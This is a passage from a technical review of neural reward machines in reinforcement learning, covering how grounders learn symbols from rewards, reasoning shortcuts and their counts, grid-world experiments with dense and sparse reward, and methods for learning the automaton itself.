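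Immediate penalties also help, even when rewards are otherwise sparse. Umili and colleagues say these penalties make symbols to avoid easier to learn, and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* reports that its grounder learned faster on tasks with something to avoid.

Even dense rewards do not distinguish the three states on one level. Whichever target the agent reaches first, the reward rises by the same amount, so all six ways of naming the three targets fit the rewards equally well. The gem and the empty cell never change the state, so the rewards do not distinguish them from each other either.

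### Reasoning shortcuts

The same problem affects other systems that train a neural network through fixed logical rules. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call it "reasoning shortcuts" and set out to analyse it systematically in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

We can describe a reasoning shortcut in a reward machine as a map α from the true symbols to the symbols that the grounder reports. If the grounder labels every door as a pickaxe, then α(door) = pickaxe. A map is consistent with an episode if the machine gives the same reward at every step whether it reads the reported symbols or the true ones. A map is a reasoning shortcut if it gets at least one symbol wrong and is still consistent with every recorded episode.

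Umili and colleagues call a shortcut unremovable if it is consistent with every possible sequence of symbols. Such a shortcut depends only on the machine, so no amount of data removes it. Their counts include the correct map, so a count of 1 means there are no shortcuts.

The running task, pickaxe and then door without touching lava, has a count of 1. It has four symbols and therefore 4⁴ = 256 maps, and a few short sequences eliminate all but one:

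- Pickaxe, door gives rewards 0, +1. No other pair of symbols does this from the start, so the grounder must report both correctly.
- Lava gives −1 at the first step, and no other symbol does.
- An empty cell cannot pass for lava, because it gives 0. It cannot pass for the pickaxe, because then empty, door would give +1. It cannot pass for the door, because then pickaxe, empty would give +1.

These maps treat all images of a symbol alike. A real grounder can label one empty cell "empty" and another "gem", so the number of wrong groundings can be far larger than the number of maps.

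### Counting shortcuts by hand

With five symbols, a to e, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 maps from actual symbols to reported ones. Take the task "visit a and b", in either order. The sequence a, b succeeds, so the grounder must report one of these symbols as a and the other as b, which it can do in 2 ways. It cannot report c, d or e as a or b, because then visiting that symbol and only one of a or b could count as success. But c, d and e never change the machine's state, so the grounder can report each of them as any of the three, in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. This gives 2 × 27 = 54 maps consistent with the rewards.

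For "visit a, b and c", the targets can exchange names in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The two remaining symbols can be mapped in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 maps. The same reasoning reproduces all eight counts that Umili and colleagues published. The last column gives the number of one-to-one maps, in which no two symbols share a label.

| Task | Choices for named symbols | Choices for the rest | Consistent maps | One-to-one |
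|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 2 | 27 | 54 | 12 |
| Visit a, b and c | 6 | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| a, then b | 1 | 27 | 27 | 6 |
| a, then b; also visit c | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c and d | 8 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| a, then b; avoid c | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| a, then b; avoid c and d | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If the task requires an order, a and b can no longer be swapped, but "a, then b" still allows 27 maps because it doesn't involve the other three symbols. The count falls to between 4 and 8 only when the task combines at least three symbols in different roles. Two forbidden symbols have the same role, so the grounder can report either of them as c or d, giving 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities.

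Rewards can leave the meanings of symbols ambiguous even when no two symbols can trade places. Suppose a task succeeds when the agent steps directly from a to b, from b to c or from c to a. Swapping any two of these symbols changes which sequences succeed, but replacing a with b, b with c and c with a does not. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that for logical constraints, ruling out every swap is necessary but not sufficient for a unique one-to-one mapping, because rotations of three or more symbols can still be possible.

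### Searching for shortcuts

A brute-force program can test, for each map, whether the relabelled task is logically equivalent to the original. Umili and colleagues wrote a faster search, which tests maps on short sequences and lengthens the sequences only when necessary.

1. Start with every map as a candidate, and give each one a set of test sequences containing each single symbol.
2. Run the machine on each test sequence and on its relabelled version. If any reward differs, discard the map.
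3. For each surviving map, extend its test sequences by one symbol in every possible way, but leave out the extensions that cannot reveal anything new.
4. Repeat until no map has new sequences to test. The surviving maps are the correct one and the unremovable shortcuts.

In the running task, the map that swaps pickaxe and door passes every test of length one. At length two, the sequence door, pickaxe gives rewards 0, 0, while the relabelled version gives 0, +1, so the search discards the map.

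Three rules keep the search small. The first is to discard a map after a single mismatch in rewards. This is sound because extending a sequence doesn't change its earlier rewards, so the mismatch remains.

The second rule stops extending a sequence once the original and relabelled runs have both reached absorbing states, because their rewards already agree and can no longer change.

The third rule leaves out a new symbol if it changes the state in neither run, because any later mismatch will also appear without that symbol.

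The search took between 0.18 and 1.02 seconds on the eight tasks, while brute force took between 214 and 668 seconds. The speed-up ranged from about 650 to 2,400 times. (The printed pseudocode deletes a map when its test set stops growing, even if the map has passed every test. The accompanying text has the correct rule, which is to keep it.)

How well the pruning works depends on how the machine moves between states. Navigation tasks mostly move forwards through their states, so their sequences soon stop changing state. A machine that switches between two states at every step has no absorbing states and no step without a change, so the search as described would never finish on it. It would be safer to record which pairs of states the two runs have reached together and stop extending a sequence when it repeats a pair. An eight-state machine has at most 64 such pairs for each map.

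The number of maps is a bigger obstacle. Eight symbols have 16.8 million maps, and ten have 10 billion. At the speed of a search that takes 0.2 seconds for five symbols, eight symbols would take about 18 minutes and ten would take about a week. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of constraints is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For larger problems, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes countrss, a tool that writes the conditions on a map as one logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has without listing them.

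### Do unremovable shortcuts matter?

Umili and colleagues called these counts "relatively low" in 2024, comparing 27 with the maximum of 3,125. Marconato and colleagues, who include Umili, call them extremely high. A count of 27 out of 3,125 means that the task rules out nearly all wrong answers, but relying on the symbols requires a count of 1, which none of the eight tasks achieves.

Marconato and colleagues nevertheless argue that the shortcuts do not harm learning on a single task. They reason that the shortcuts only rename symbols and never merge them, so the grounder still distinguishes everything relevant to the task.

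The table contradicts this reason. In "visit a and b", 21 of the 27 ways to report c, d and e merge at least two of them. Across the eight tasks, 89 of the 133 consistent maps merge symbols. Some merged symbols even appear in the task description. For example, when the agent must avoid both c and d, a grounder can report both as c.

The conclusion about single tasks still holds, for a different reason. Suppose the grounder has learned an unremovable shortcut α and is certain of its outputs. After each observation s′, the machine moves from q to

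q′ = δ_t(q, α(L(s′))),

and predicts the reward δ_r(q′). By the definition of an unremovable shortcut, this is always the true reward. The pairs of observation and machine state therefore still form an ordinary Markov decision process, and a policy can do as well with these wrong symbols as with the right ones.

Merging is harmless here because a shortcut can merge only symbols that have the same effect on the machine. If the machine has no redundant states, two symbols can share a label only when they lead to the same next state from every state the machine can reach. In the three-target task, the gem and the empty cell meet this condition, but the pickaxe and the door do not.

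Wrong symbol names can mislead a person who reads the machine, and the rewards give no sign of the error. If the grounder swaps pickaxe and door, the state "has visited the pickaxe" means that the agent has visited the door. If it merges gem and empty, a log of the agent's symbols may list gems where there are none.

The grounder's confidence doesn't show whether its naming is correct, either. In "visit a and b", the rewards support both namings equally, so an uncertain grounder might give each target probability 0.5 of being a and 0.5 of being b. But the machine treats the two images as independent, so it assigns some probability to two visits to a or two visits to b. After the agent has visited both targets, the machine gives success a probability of only 0.5. Either definite naming raises this to 1, so training favours a confident answer whether or not it is correct. Marconato and colleagues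 describe the same effect in a task about whether two digits differ.

Training several grounders from different random weights and comparing their labels can expose the ambiguity. If both namings of a and b are equally likely, five grounders all agree by chance one time in 16. Agreement is weaker evidence when something in the training procedure favours one naming, because the grounders may then all make the same mistake.

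Shortcuts do the most damage when a grounder moves to another task. A grounder that swapped a and b in "visit a and b" will send an agent to b first when the new task is "a, then b". In a more serious example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and its recogniser learns to label both as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should. If a new rule lets it proceed in an emergency when there is no pedestrian, it will also drive on when there is a pedestrian, because the recogniser labels the pedestrian as a red light.

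Merged symbols are also harder to repair than swapped ones. If the grounder has swapped two names, the designer can detect the swap by comparing its outputs with a few labelled images, then reverse it. If it reports gems and empty cells as the same symbol, renaming that symbol cannot separate them. Only 12 of the 54 maps for "visit a and b" are one-to-one, so a grounder that has learned one of the other 42 would need retraining before it could handle a task that involves c, d and e separately.

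### Shortcuts caused by limited exploration

The running task has no unremovable shortcuts, but its grounder can still learn the wrong symbols from incomplete experience. The table shows how many of the 256 maps, including the correct one, are consistent with each of three sets of episodes. Under dense reward, each of the four machine states has a different reward.

| Episodes in the training data | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
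|---|---|---|
| Every sequence that never reaches success | 16 | 2 |
| Only empty, pickaxe, empty, door | 12 | 4 |
| Every possible sequence | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the agent has explored thoroughly but has never gone from the pickaxe to the door. The penalty identifies lava. Under sparse reward, a grounder that never outputs pickaxe or never outputs door will never predict success, so it is consistent with all these failures. Fifteen maps have one or both of these errors, and a single successful episode rules them all out. Under dense reward, the reward rises as soon as the agent reaches the pickaxe. Only the door remains uncertain, because in a failed episode it has no more effect than an empty cell.

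In the second row, the agent always follows the same successful route and never sees lava, so the grounder could label lava as any of the four symbols. Under sparse reward, the grounder could also mistake the first empty cell for the pickaxe, since the agent crosses that cell before reaching the door. Dense reward prevents that mistake, but it can't provide information about lava.

With complete data, all eight counts are the same whether the machine gives dense reward or outputs only whether the task is satisfied. But dense reward lets the grounder learn the same facts from fewer and less successful episodes, which matters early in training, when the policy seldom completes the task.

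Shortcuts from limited exploration can harm the current task, unlike unremovable shortcuts. If the grounder labels empty cells as pickaxes, the agent may go straight to the door. It gets a reward of 0 there, which lets the next round of training correct the mistake. Unseen lava is riskier, because a failed episode may be the first evidence that the grounder has mislabelled it.

### Removing shortcuts

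More exploration can remove only the shortcuts that come from missing data. The others require information that the task's own rewards do not contain.

The most direct source is a few labelled images, which the designer can add to training with an extra loss term for wrong labels. In "visit a and b", one labelled image of a reduces the 54 maps to 27, since it also settles b. Labelling c, d and e in turn reduces them to 9, 3 and 1. So four labels are enough if the grounder extends each label to all images of the same symbol. If another part of training prevented the grounder from merging symbols, three labels would be enough, because only one name would be left for the last symbol.

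Takemura and colleagues show that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, because each label eliminates a fixed share of those remaining. Their introductory example has images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and requires the digits assigned to the images of 0 and 3 to add up to 3, and likewise those assigned to the images of 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules. Labelling the image of 1 also determines the label for the image of 2, so only two assignments remain, one with 0 and 3 correct and one with them swapped. The paper says that four remain, which would be correct if different images could share a digit, but then there would be 16 assignments to begin with.

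Labelling concepts has worked less well on real images. In results collected by Marconato and colleagues, it removed all shortcuts on digit arithmetic and two artificial visual benchmarks, but not on BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes. They also warn that a flexible network can fit every labelled combination of concepts and still get the unlabelled combinations wrong.

A richer task can replace some of the labels. "Visit a, then b; also visit d; avoid c" gives each of the five symbols a different role, with e as the empty cell, so only the correct map is consistent with the task. But the extra requirements make success rarer, so the agent may take longer to collect the episodes it needs to identify the symbols. They also change what the agent must do, which isn't always acceptable.

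Training one grounder on several tasks avoids this problem, because each task can stay simple. A map is possible only if it is consistent with every task. "Visit a and b" and "visit b and c" each allow 54 maps, but only 4 maps satisfy both. The first task allows b to be reported as a or b, and the second as b or c, so b must be reported as b, which also determines a and c. Adding "visit c and d" determines d and e, leaving only the correct map. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* relies on this effect instead of dense reward.

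The choice of tasks matters more than their number. Together, "visit a and b" and "visit c and d" also leave 4 maps. Repeating either task, or adding "visit a, b, c and d", removes none of them, because swapping a with b, or c with d, leaves all these tasks unchanged. Marconato and colleagues overlook a similar symmetry when they recommend training on sums and products of digits together. Their examples are 4 and 5, with sum 9 and product 20, and 3 and 2, with sum 5 and product 6. They state that only the correct digits fit, but swapping 4 with 5 also fits, because the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum or product.

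## Experiments on single tasks

Umili and colleagues tested neural reward machines on small grid worlds in 2023, 2024 and 2026. In each study, the agent had the correct automaton for its task but had to learn the symbols from rewards.

### The two worlds and the eight tasks

The items in the grid worlds come from the video game Minecraft. The agent moves left, right, up or down among cells that are empty or hold a pickaxe, a gem, a door or lava, so there are five symbols. The agent observes a 64 by 64 pixel picture of the grid in the image version, and only its own x and y coordinates in the position version.

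The 2024 and 2026 studies used the eight tasks in the table below, where F means "eventually" and G means "always". The last column gives the number of states in the smallest automaton for each task.

| Class | Task | LTLf formula | Machine states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Visit a and b | F a ∧ F b | 4 |
| Sequential | Visit a, b and c | F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 8 |
| Sequential | a, then b | F(a ∧ F b) | 3 |
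| Sequential | a, then b; also visit c | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c | 6 |
| Avoidance | Visit a and b; avoid c | F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c | 5 |
| Avoidance | Visit a and b; avoid c and d | F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 5 |
| Avoidance | a, then b; avoid c | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c | 4 |
| Avoidance | a, then b; avoid c and d | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 4 |

Both studies compared three agents, which all learned with A2C and the same settings but had different information about the task.

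| Agent | Rewards | Task automaton | True symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | yes | no | no |
| Neural reward machine | yes | yes | no |
| Classical reward machine | yes | yes | yes |

Umili and colleagues treat the classical machine's performance as an upper bound. If the grounder learns every symbol correctly, the neural machine computes the same states as the classical one, so the difference in their performance should show how much is lost by having to learn the symbols.

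### The studies of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 workshop paper used one task in the image version, with a dense reward. The agent had to collect the pickaxe and the gem in any order, then go to the door, without ever touching lava. Umili and colleagues first trained the grounder without a learning agent, on 40 simulated episodes of 30 steps, half of them successful. They kept a fifth of the episodes for testing. The model predicted rewards very accurately, although its grounder did not distinguish the gem from the pickaxe, which have the same role in the task. An image network followed by an LSTM, trained on the same episodes without the automaton, reached only 40% accuracy and almost never predicted the two rarest rewards.

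They then trained the grounder and the policy together for 1,000 episodes, with three random seeds. The agent with the automaton earned more reward than the LSTM agent. Its reward predictions were accurate almost from the start, but its symbol accuracy peaked only after about 800 episodes. Only a completed episode can identify the door, and the agent rarely completed one early on. Accurate reward prediction early in training is therefore weak evidence that the symbols are right.

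The 2024 conference paper extended the test to all eight tasks and both versions of the world, with dense reward, five seeds and 10,000 episodes per run. Umili and colleagues found that the agent using the neural machine earned rewards between those of the other two agents, often close to those of the agent using the classical machine, especially in the position version. The LSTM agent often settled early on a poor policy and struggled most with the avoidance tasks.

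### Dense and sparse reward in the 2026 study

In February 2026, Umili and colleagues repeated these experiments with ten seeds per configuration and added sparse reward, which is positive for success, negative for irreversible failure, and 0 otherwise. They scaled all rewards so that the best possible total was 100. The worst was 0 on sequential tasks, where the agent can't fail irreversibly, and −100 on avoidance tasks.

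| Reward | Tasks | Classical machine | Neural machine | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Sequential | 100 | almost 100 | lower |
| Dense | Avoidance | 100 | almost 100 | much lower |
| Sparse | Sequential | reaches 70–80, then declines | lower | slightly below the neural machine |
| Sparse | Avoidance | about 0 | about 0; better than the classical machine with images | lower |

With dense reward, the neural machine performs almost as well as the classical one on both classes of task, and the gap is again smallest in the position version. Having to learn the symbols lowers the agent's performance only slightly here, since the rewards reflect each step of progress.

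Sparse reward removes most of this benefit on the sequential tasks. It affects both the grounder and the policy, because they learn from the same rewards. The classical machine already has the true symbols, so its drop from 100 to between 70 and 80 must come from the difficulty of learning the policy. The neural machine loses more because it also has to learn the symbols. Umili and colleagues attribute this further loss to insufficient feedback, which fits the ambiguity of a single reward at the end of an episode. A plot of symbol accuracy would test this explanation, but the main results include only rewards.

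On the avoidance tasks with sparse reward, the agent using the neural reward machine and the agent using the classical one both end up scoring near 0. Umili and colleagues include this among the settings where their method performs comparably to the classical machine. The scores do match, but both agents learn only to stay off the forbidden cells and never complete the required visits.

An agent might settle for this because exploring can have a lower expected reward than staying safe. Suppose exploring completes the task in 5% of episodes and ends in lava in 20%. The expected reward is 0.05 × 100 − 0.20 × 100 = −15, while staying on cells it knows to be safe earns 0. A learning algorithm that follows the rewards will therefore reduce exploration before the agent has learned how to succeed. Knowing the true symbols doesn't change this, and Umili and colleagues point out that a random policy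 rarely completes the sequence. They leave better exploration strategies out of scope.

### Doing better than the upper bound

The neural machine outperformed the classical one on avoidance tasks with sparse reward and images, which Umili and colleagues call surprising. They attribute its strength at avoidance to the grounder learning forbidden symbols easily, which probably helps the agent avoid them. But the classical machine can recognize these symbols from the start, so this can explain why the neural machine would match it, but not why it did better.

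It also isn't clear how much recognising lava helps an agent avoid it. The machine enters the failure state only after the agent has stepped into the lava. Before that, the policy must rely on its own image features, which come from a separate network, to avoid dangerous moves. The machine state can still help the critic, which otherwise can't detect whether an episode has already failed and may wrongly attribute the low reward to later actions.

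Avoiding lava also requires no memory. When the items never move, the current observation determines which moves lead into lava, so an agent with neither an automaton nor a recurrent network could in principle score 0. Knowing the true machine state helps an agent complete the visits, but neither agent completed them. The classical machine therefore had little advantage in avoiding lava, which decided the scores.

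The classical machine sets an upper bound on what the best policy can achieve, but it doesn't guarantee a better result from every training run. Small differences in training can put either agent ahead, so the lead may be chance. Errors in the neural machine's belief might also have varied the agent's behaviour and kept it exploring for longer, though the experiments don't test this.

### What a fixed layout makes easy

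The items stay in the same cells in every episode. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* points out that this makes symbol grounding as trivial as recognising one image for each symbol.

In a five-by-five grid with fixed items, for example, only the agent's position changes, so there are 25 possible images, and the grounder can memorise a symbol for each. If the four items could occupy any four different cells, there would be about 7.6 million images, and the grounder would have to learn to recognise a pickaxe wherever it appears. The position version can't test this, because coordinates contain no information about an object's appearance. If the pickaxe moved, that version's grounder would still output its symbol for the old cell.

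The experiments test whether the grounder can learn which places matter from delayed rewards passed back through an automaton, but not whether it can recognise an object in a new place. A fixed layout also makes the policy easier to learn, and if every episode starts in the same cell, a single list of moves solves the task.

### How fair the comparison is

The LSTM agent is the only baseline that has to build its own memory, and it may be a weak baseline. In 2023, Umili and colleagues tried several LSTM sizes and found that one layer of 256 units worked best, but the 2024 study used two layers of 50 units.

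The neural machine also gets more training. Its grounder makes up to 100 passes through stored episodes in each round, while the LSTM learns only from the A2C updates. Training an LSTM to predict rewards on the same stored episodes would help separate the automaton's effect from that of the extra training.

The comparison omits an even simpler baseline that dense reward allows, an agent that receives the latest reward as an input. In "a, then b", the three machine states have three different rewards. If the environment outputs the current state's reward at every step, as a Moore machine does, the latest reward reveals the state, so this agent would need neither an automaton nor a memory during training.

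The results are mostly training curves averaged over a class of tasks, which can hide large differences between tasks. An average of 75 on the four sequential tasks could mean partial success on all of them, or complete success on three and none on the fourth. The 2024 paper plots each task separately, but only for dense reward.

All these experiments use A2C, five symbols and automata with at most eight states. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* used the same worlds and algorithm for its tests with an unknown automaton, so it doesn't widen the range of environments or algorithms tested. The evidence supports a clear advantage over this particular LSTM agent when reward is dense, but the size of the advantage over a well-tuned recurrent agent is unknown.

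### When ordinary recurrent memory learns

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (August 2026) help to explain why a recurrent agent might fail. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, they trained five kinds of recurrent memory and a memoryless control with PPO, using ten seeds for each setting. They also tested exploration bonuses, extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar observations. None of their agents received an automaton's state.

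They used three environments:

- In MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path to a goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it has to remember which steps were safe.
- In MemoryS13, the agent must find an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. Guessing succeeds half the time.
- In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse order.

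The table shows success rates for an LSTM and for GatedDeltaNet, a newer recurrent design. The bonus is E3B, which rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode.

| Environment and reward | LSTM | LSTM with bonus | GatedDeltaNet | GatedDeltaNet with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MysteryPath, success only | 14% | 17% | 17% | 63% |
| MysteryPath, reward for progress | 26% | 18% | 67% | 65% |
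| MysteryPath, penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 17% | 0% | 58% |
| MemoryS13, narrow view, success only | 50% | 98% | 76% | 97% |
| TinyReproduce, reward at the end | 91% | 93% | 33% | 31% |

An LSTM can evidently remember ten symbols when the environment shows them on a fixed schedule. In MemoryS13 it has to remember only one object, yet it does no better than chance until a bonus leads it to look for that object. The grid-world tasks also require little memory, since the agent only needs to remember which of two or three items it has visited. The LSTM agent's poor results there may therefore be due more to exploration or training settings than to limited memory.

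In MysteryPath, the exploration bonus barely helps the LSTM but greatly helps GatedDeltaNet, which makes better use of what it finds. Rewarding progress also helps GatedDeltaNet far more than the LSTM. A stronger baseline for the neural reward machine would therefore need a bonus and would have to be tried with different recurrent networks.

The penalty results closely resemble those on the sparse avoidance tasks. Malegaonkar and colleagues penalized the agent 1/128 for each step off the path, which leaves the best policy unchanged because a perfect agent never incurs the penalty. Without a bonus, every kind of agent learned to stay on the known safe cells until the episode ran out, and none reached the goal in 20 million steps. A second bonus, NovelD, restored GatedDeltaNet's success rate to 59%, although it added only about 0.3 times the penalty per step. A similar bonus might help both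 the classical and the neural machine on sparse avoidance tasks, where they stop at 0.

Malegaonkar and colleagues also use reward machines to analyse what an agent can learn from each reward. They call a reward structurally sparse if an automaton can reproduce the expected return without tracking all the history needed to predict what comes next. MysteryPath is an example, because an automaton with one non-final state can give the +1 reward at the goal without tracking the path. Using that automaton in a neural reward machine would give the policy no useful memory. But in the grid-world tasks, the reward depends on the visits the agent has to remember, so the automaton provides the memory the policy needs.

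## Learning the automaton as well as the symbols

In all of Umili and colleagues' single-task experiments above, the agent started with the correct automaton. If nobody can write one, the same layer can learn it. The transition and reward matrices become trainable, and the reward-prediction loss updates them together with the grounder. For the running task, this adds 76 trainable parameters. The program can collect the possible reward values from the episodes, but the designer still has to guess how many machine states and symbols the task needs.

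### What rewards determine about a machine

The state labels in a learned machine are arbitrary. If we swap q1 and q2 everywhere in the matrices, every prediction stays the same. With the starting state fixed, there are 6 ways to label the other three states of the running task.

Learning the automaton also makes the symbols' names arbitrary. With a fixed machine, a grounder that swaps pickaxe and door makes wrong predictions. When the machine is learned, training can swap their transition matrices as well, which cancels the error, so all 24 ways of naming the four symbols fit the rewards equally well. For "a, then b" with five symbols, the number of consistent maps rises from 27 to 540, because there are five possible labels for a, four for b, and 27 ways to map c, d and e to the remaining three.

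A wrong guess about the number of states matters mainly when it is too low, because a machine with too few states cannot represent the task. Extra states are either unreachable or duplicates of others, and a standard algorithm can remove them. Two states are duplicates if they give the same reward and each symbol takes them to the same state or to two states that are also duplicates. The reduced machine is the smallest deterministic one with the same behavior, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. Similarly, the task needs only one symbol for each different effect on the machine, so a gem and an empty cell can share a symbol if they have the same effect.

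This holds only if the data contain every sequence that would tell two machines apart, and the environment may make some sequences impossible. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee machine. The task is to fetch coffee and then go to the office, but the smallest machine that fits all episodes checks only whether the agent has reached the office. It predicts every reward correctly in that building, but would be wrong in one where the agent could reach the office without passing the coffee machine.

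### Learning an automaton from known symbols

The problem is easier when the symbols are known, and Umili and colleagues studied this case in their 2024 work on DeepDFA. The data are strings of letters, each with a label for "accept" or "reject". The layer multiplies the starting vector by one matrix per letter, and a sigmoid function gives each state a probability of accepting. The loss compares the final probability with the label. The procedure has four steps:

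1. Choose more states than the target is likely to have.
2. Train for up to 200 epochs, starting at temperature 1 and multiplying the temperature by 0.999 after each epoch.
3. Evaluate the matrices at a temperature of 0.00001, which leaves only the largest entry in each row.
4. Merge duplicate states with Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for minimising automata.

The falling temperature contributes less to the sharpening than you would expect from the description, since it is still 0.82 after 200 epochs. Most of the sharpening must come from training itself, and the rest from the rounding in step 3.

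The first test used the Tomita languages, seven standard benchmark languages over two letters whose automata have at most five states. DeepDFA classified every test string correctly and found the exact number of states for all seven. The second test used random automata with 10 to 30 states. The training strings had up to 30 letters and the test strings 90. For the largest automata, these lengths were 50 and 150.

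Umili and colleagues compared DeepDFA with two main alternatives. One is DFA-Inductor, an exact solver that expresses the existence of an n-state automaton fitting all the strings as a propositional formula and searches for a solution. The other trains an ordinary recurrent network and then extracts an automaton by querying it. The table shows test accuracy, the number of states found and the running time for random automata with three letters.

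| States in the target | DeepDFA | Extraction from a recurrent network | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100%, 10.6 states, 43 s | 97.4%, 296 states, 208 s | 100%, 10 states, 129 s |
| 20 | 99.9%, 18.7 states, 55 s | 69.5%, 390 states, 334 s | 100%, 18.4 states, 857 s |
| 30 | 100%, 28.0 states, 866 s | 61.7%, 373 states, 2,424 s | out of memory |

The two neural methods ran on a GPU and the solver on a CPU, so their times are only roughly comparable. The figures for the neural methods are averages over the best five of ten runs. The accuracy in the middle column is that of the extracted automaton, not the recurrent network itself.

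The exact solver handles wrong labels poorly because it must find an automaton that fits every label. With 1% of the labels flipped, it ran out of memory on five of the seven Tomita languages. On the other two, it found automata with 12 and 10 states instead of 2 and 3. DeepDFA still recovered all seven languages. On the random automata, wrong labels lowered DeepDFA's accuracy by a few points, and it sometimes found far too many states (37 on average for the ten-state targets with three letters).

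DeepDFA also needs more states than the automaton it is learning. For a random automaton with 20 states, it performed best when the layer had at least 70. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, also succeeded with two or three times as many states as the target. Their machines have the same form, with one softmax matrix per symbol, but learn to imitate an expert program that works on a grid of symbols. At each step, the learner receives the symbol the expert read, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, but not the expert's internal state.

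After the main training, Papazov and colleagues add a penalty of 1 − ‖p‖² for each row p, where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only for a one-hot row, and its weight grows over time. They then round each row to one-hot by keeping only its largest entry. They prove that the resulting machines add and multiply binary numbers of any length and correctly simulate any Turing machine with a binary alphabet. These proofs are much stronger evidence than test accuracy that gradient descent followed by rounding can find an exact automaton.

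The training data also fit a wrong solution. The expert for addition has 11 states, and Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state machine that matches it on all numbers of up to three digits, the training length, but stops too early on longer ones. The learner had 22 or 33 states, enough to represent this machine, but five of the six runs at these sizes passed tests on 5,000-digit numbers. Why gradient descent favours the general rule is an open question. Gradient descent failed on decimal arithmetic, where the softmax machines could not fit even small training sets.

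Papazov and colleagues also show that a machine can give correct outputs without being close to an automaton. They construct matrices in which every transition has a positive probability, but the most likely output is right at every step. The right output's lead over the alternatives shrinks as the sequence gets longer. A cross-entropy loss penalises such small leads, so training a neural reward machine with it discourages them somewhat, but a count of correct predictions would not reveal them. For the same reason, the result in *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) does not fully support its conclusion. Networks trained with a gradually steeper activation function exceeded 99% accuracy, but that alone doesn't establish that they recovered the exact automaton.

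### Fully learnable neural reward machines

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili drop the assumption of known symbols. The model has three sets of trainable parameters: θ_T for the transitions, θ_R for the rewards, and the weights of the grounder g. A softmax with temperature τ turns each of them into probabilities:

T_j = softmax(θ_T,j / τ), R = softmax(θ_R / τ), p_t = softmax(g(s_t) / τ)

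The same recursion as before computes the belief and the predicted rewards from these. The alternating schedule is unchanged, except that each round updates all three sets of parameters. Each round can change what a state stands for, so the policy has to adapt to changes in the automaton as well as the grounder.

Dewidar and Umili replicated the 2024 study's setup of two grid worlds and eight tasks. They gave the machine the true number of symbols, five, and either 5 or 30 states, which makes 125 or 4,500 transition parameters. They kept the temperature at 0.5. The baseline was again the LSTM agent, and they ran each method five times per task.

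The agent with the learned machine generally earned more reward than the LSTM agent, and its lead was largest on the tasks with something to avoid. The image and position versions gave similar results. The learned machine improves on the earlier method because the only prior knowledge the agent received beyond what the LSTM agent had was the number of symbols. But the experiments don't include an agent with the correct automaton, so they don't show how much reward the agent loses by having to learn it.

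Dewidar and Umili say it is unrealistic to assume the number of symbols is known, and they plan to test rough estimates. The exact number probably matters less in their tasks than this suggests. "A, then b" needs only three symbols (a, b and everything else), and none of the eight tasks needs more than four, so five was already a mild overestimate. An underestimate would do more harm because it would force the grounder to merge symbols with different effects.

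### Is the learned machine readable?

Dewidar and Umili describe their method as far more explainable than a recurrent network because automata are finite and compact. But they report only training rewards. They do not extract a machine from the matrices, compare one with the true automaton, or measure how accurately the model predicts rewards or recognises symbols.

Changing the automaton's number of states from 5 to 30 made almost no difference to the rewards. But the smallest automaton for "visit a, b and c" has eight states, and the smallest for "a, then b; also visit c" has six. An automaton with five states cannot represent either task correctly, so similar rewards are not evidence that the learned automaton is correct.

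An agent may not need a correct machine to do well. If its policy always visits a, b and c in that order, four states are enough to track its progress. Such a machine would fail on other routes, but the agent has stopped taking them, so they are rare in new training data. A belief over five states is also a set of probabilities, which can carry more information than a single state's name. A policy can use that information, but a person can't read it as a state of an automaton.

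The fixed temperature of 0.5 makes sharp rows easier to reach, because the largest parameter in a row needs only half the lead it would need at temperature 1 to make the row equally sharp. But the temperature doesn't by itself make the machine deterministic. Only the reward-prediction loss pushes rows towards sharpness, and its effect is weak for transitions that seldom occur. With 30 states and five symbols, the machine has 150 rows, while the true automaton for "a, then b" has 15. Rows that the episodes hardly use stay close to their initial values, and rounding them produces arbitrary transitions.

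Checking a learned machine against the true one would take little work. One could round the learned machine's rows, use a few labelled images to match each learned symbol to a true one, and run the two machines side by side. With thirty learned states and eight true ones, there are at most 240 pairs of states to check. If the two states give the same reward in every pair the machines can reach together, the machines are equivalent. DeepDFA's procedure of rounding, merging and testing on longer sequences would also be useful.

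### Symbolic search

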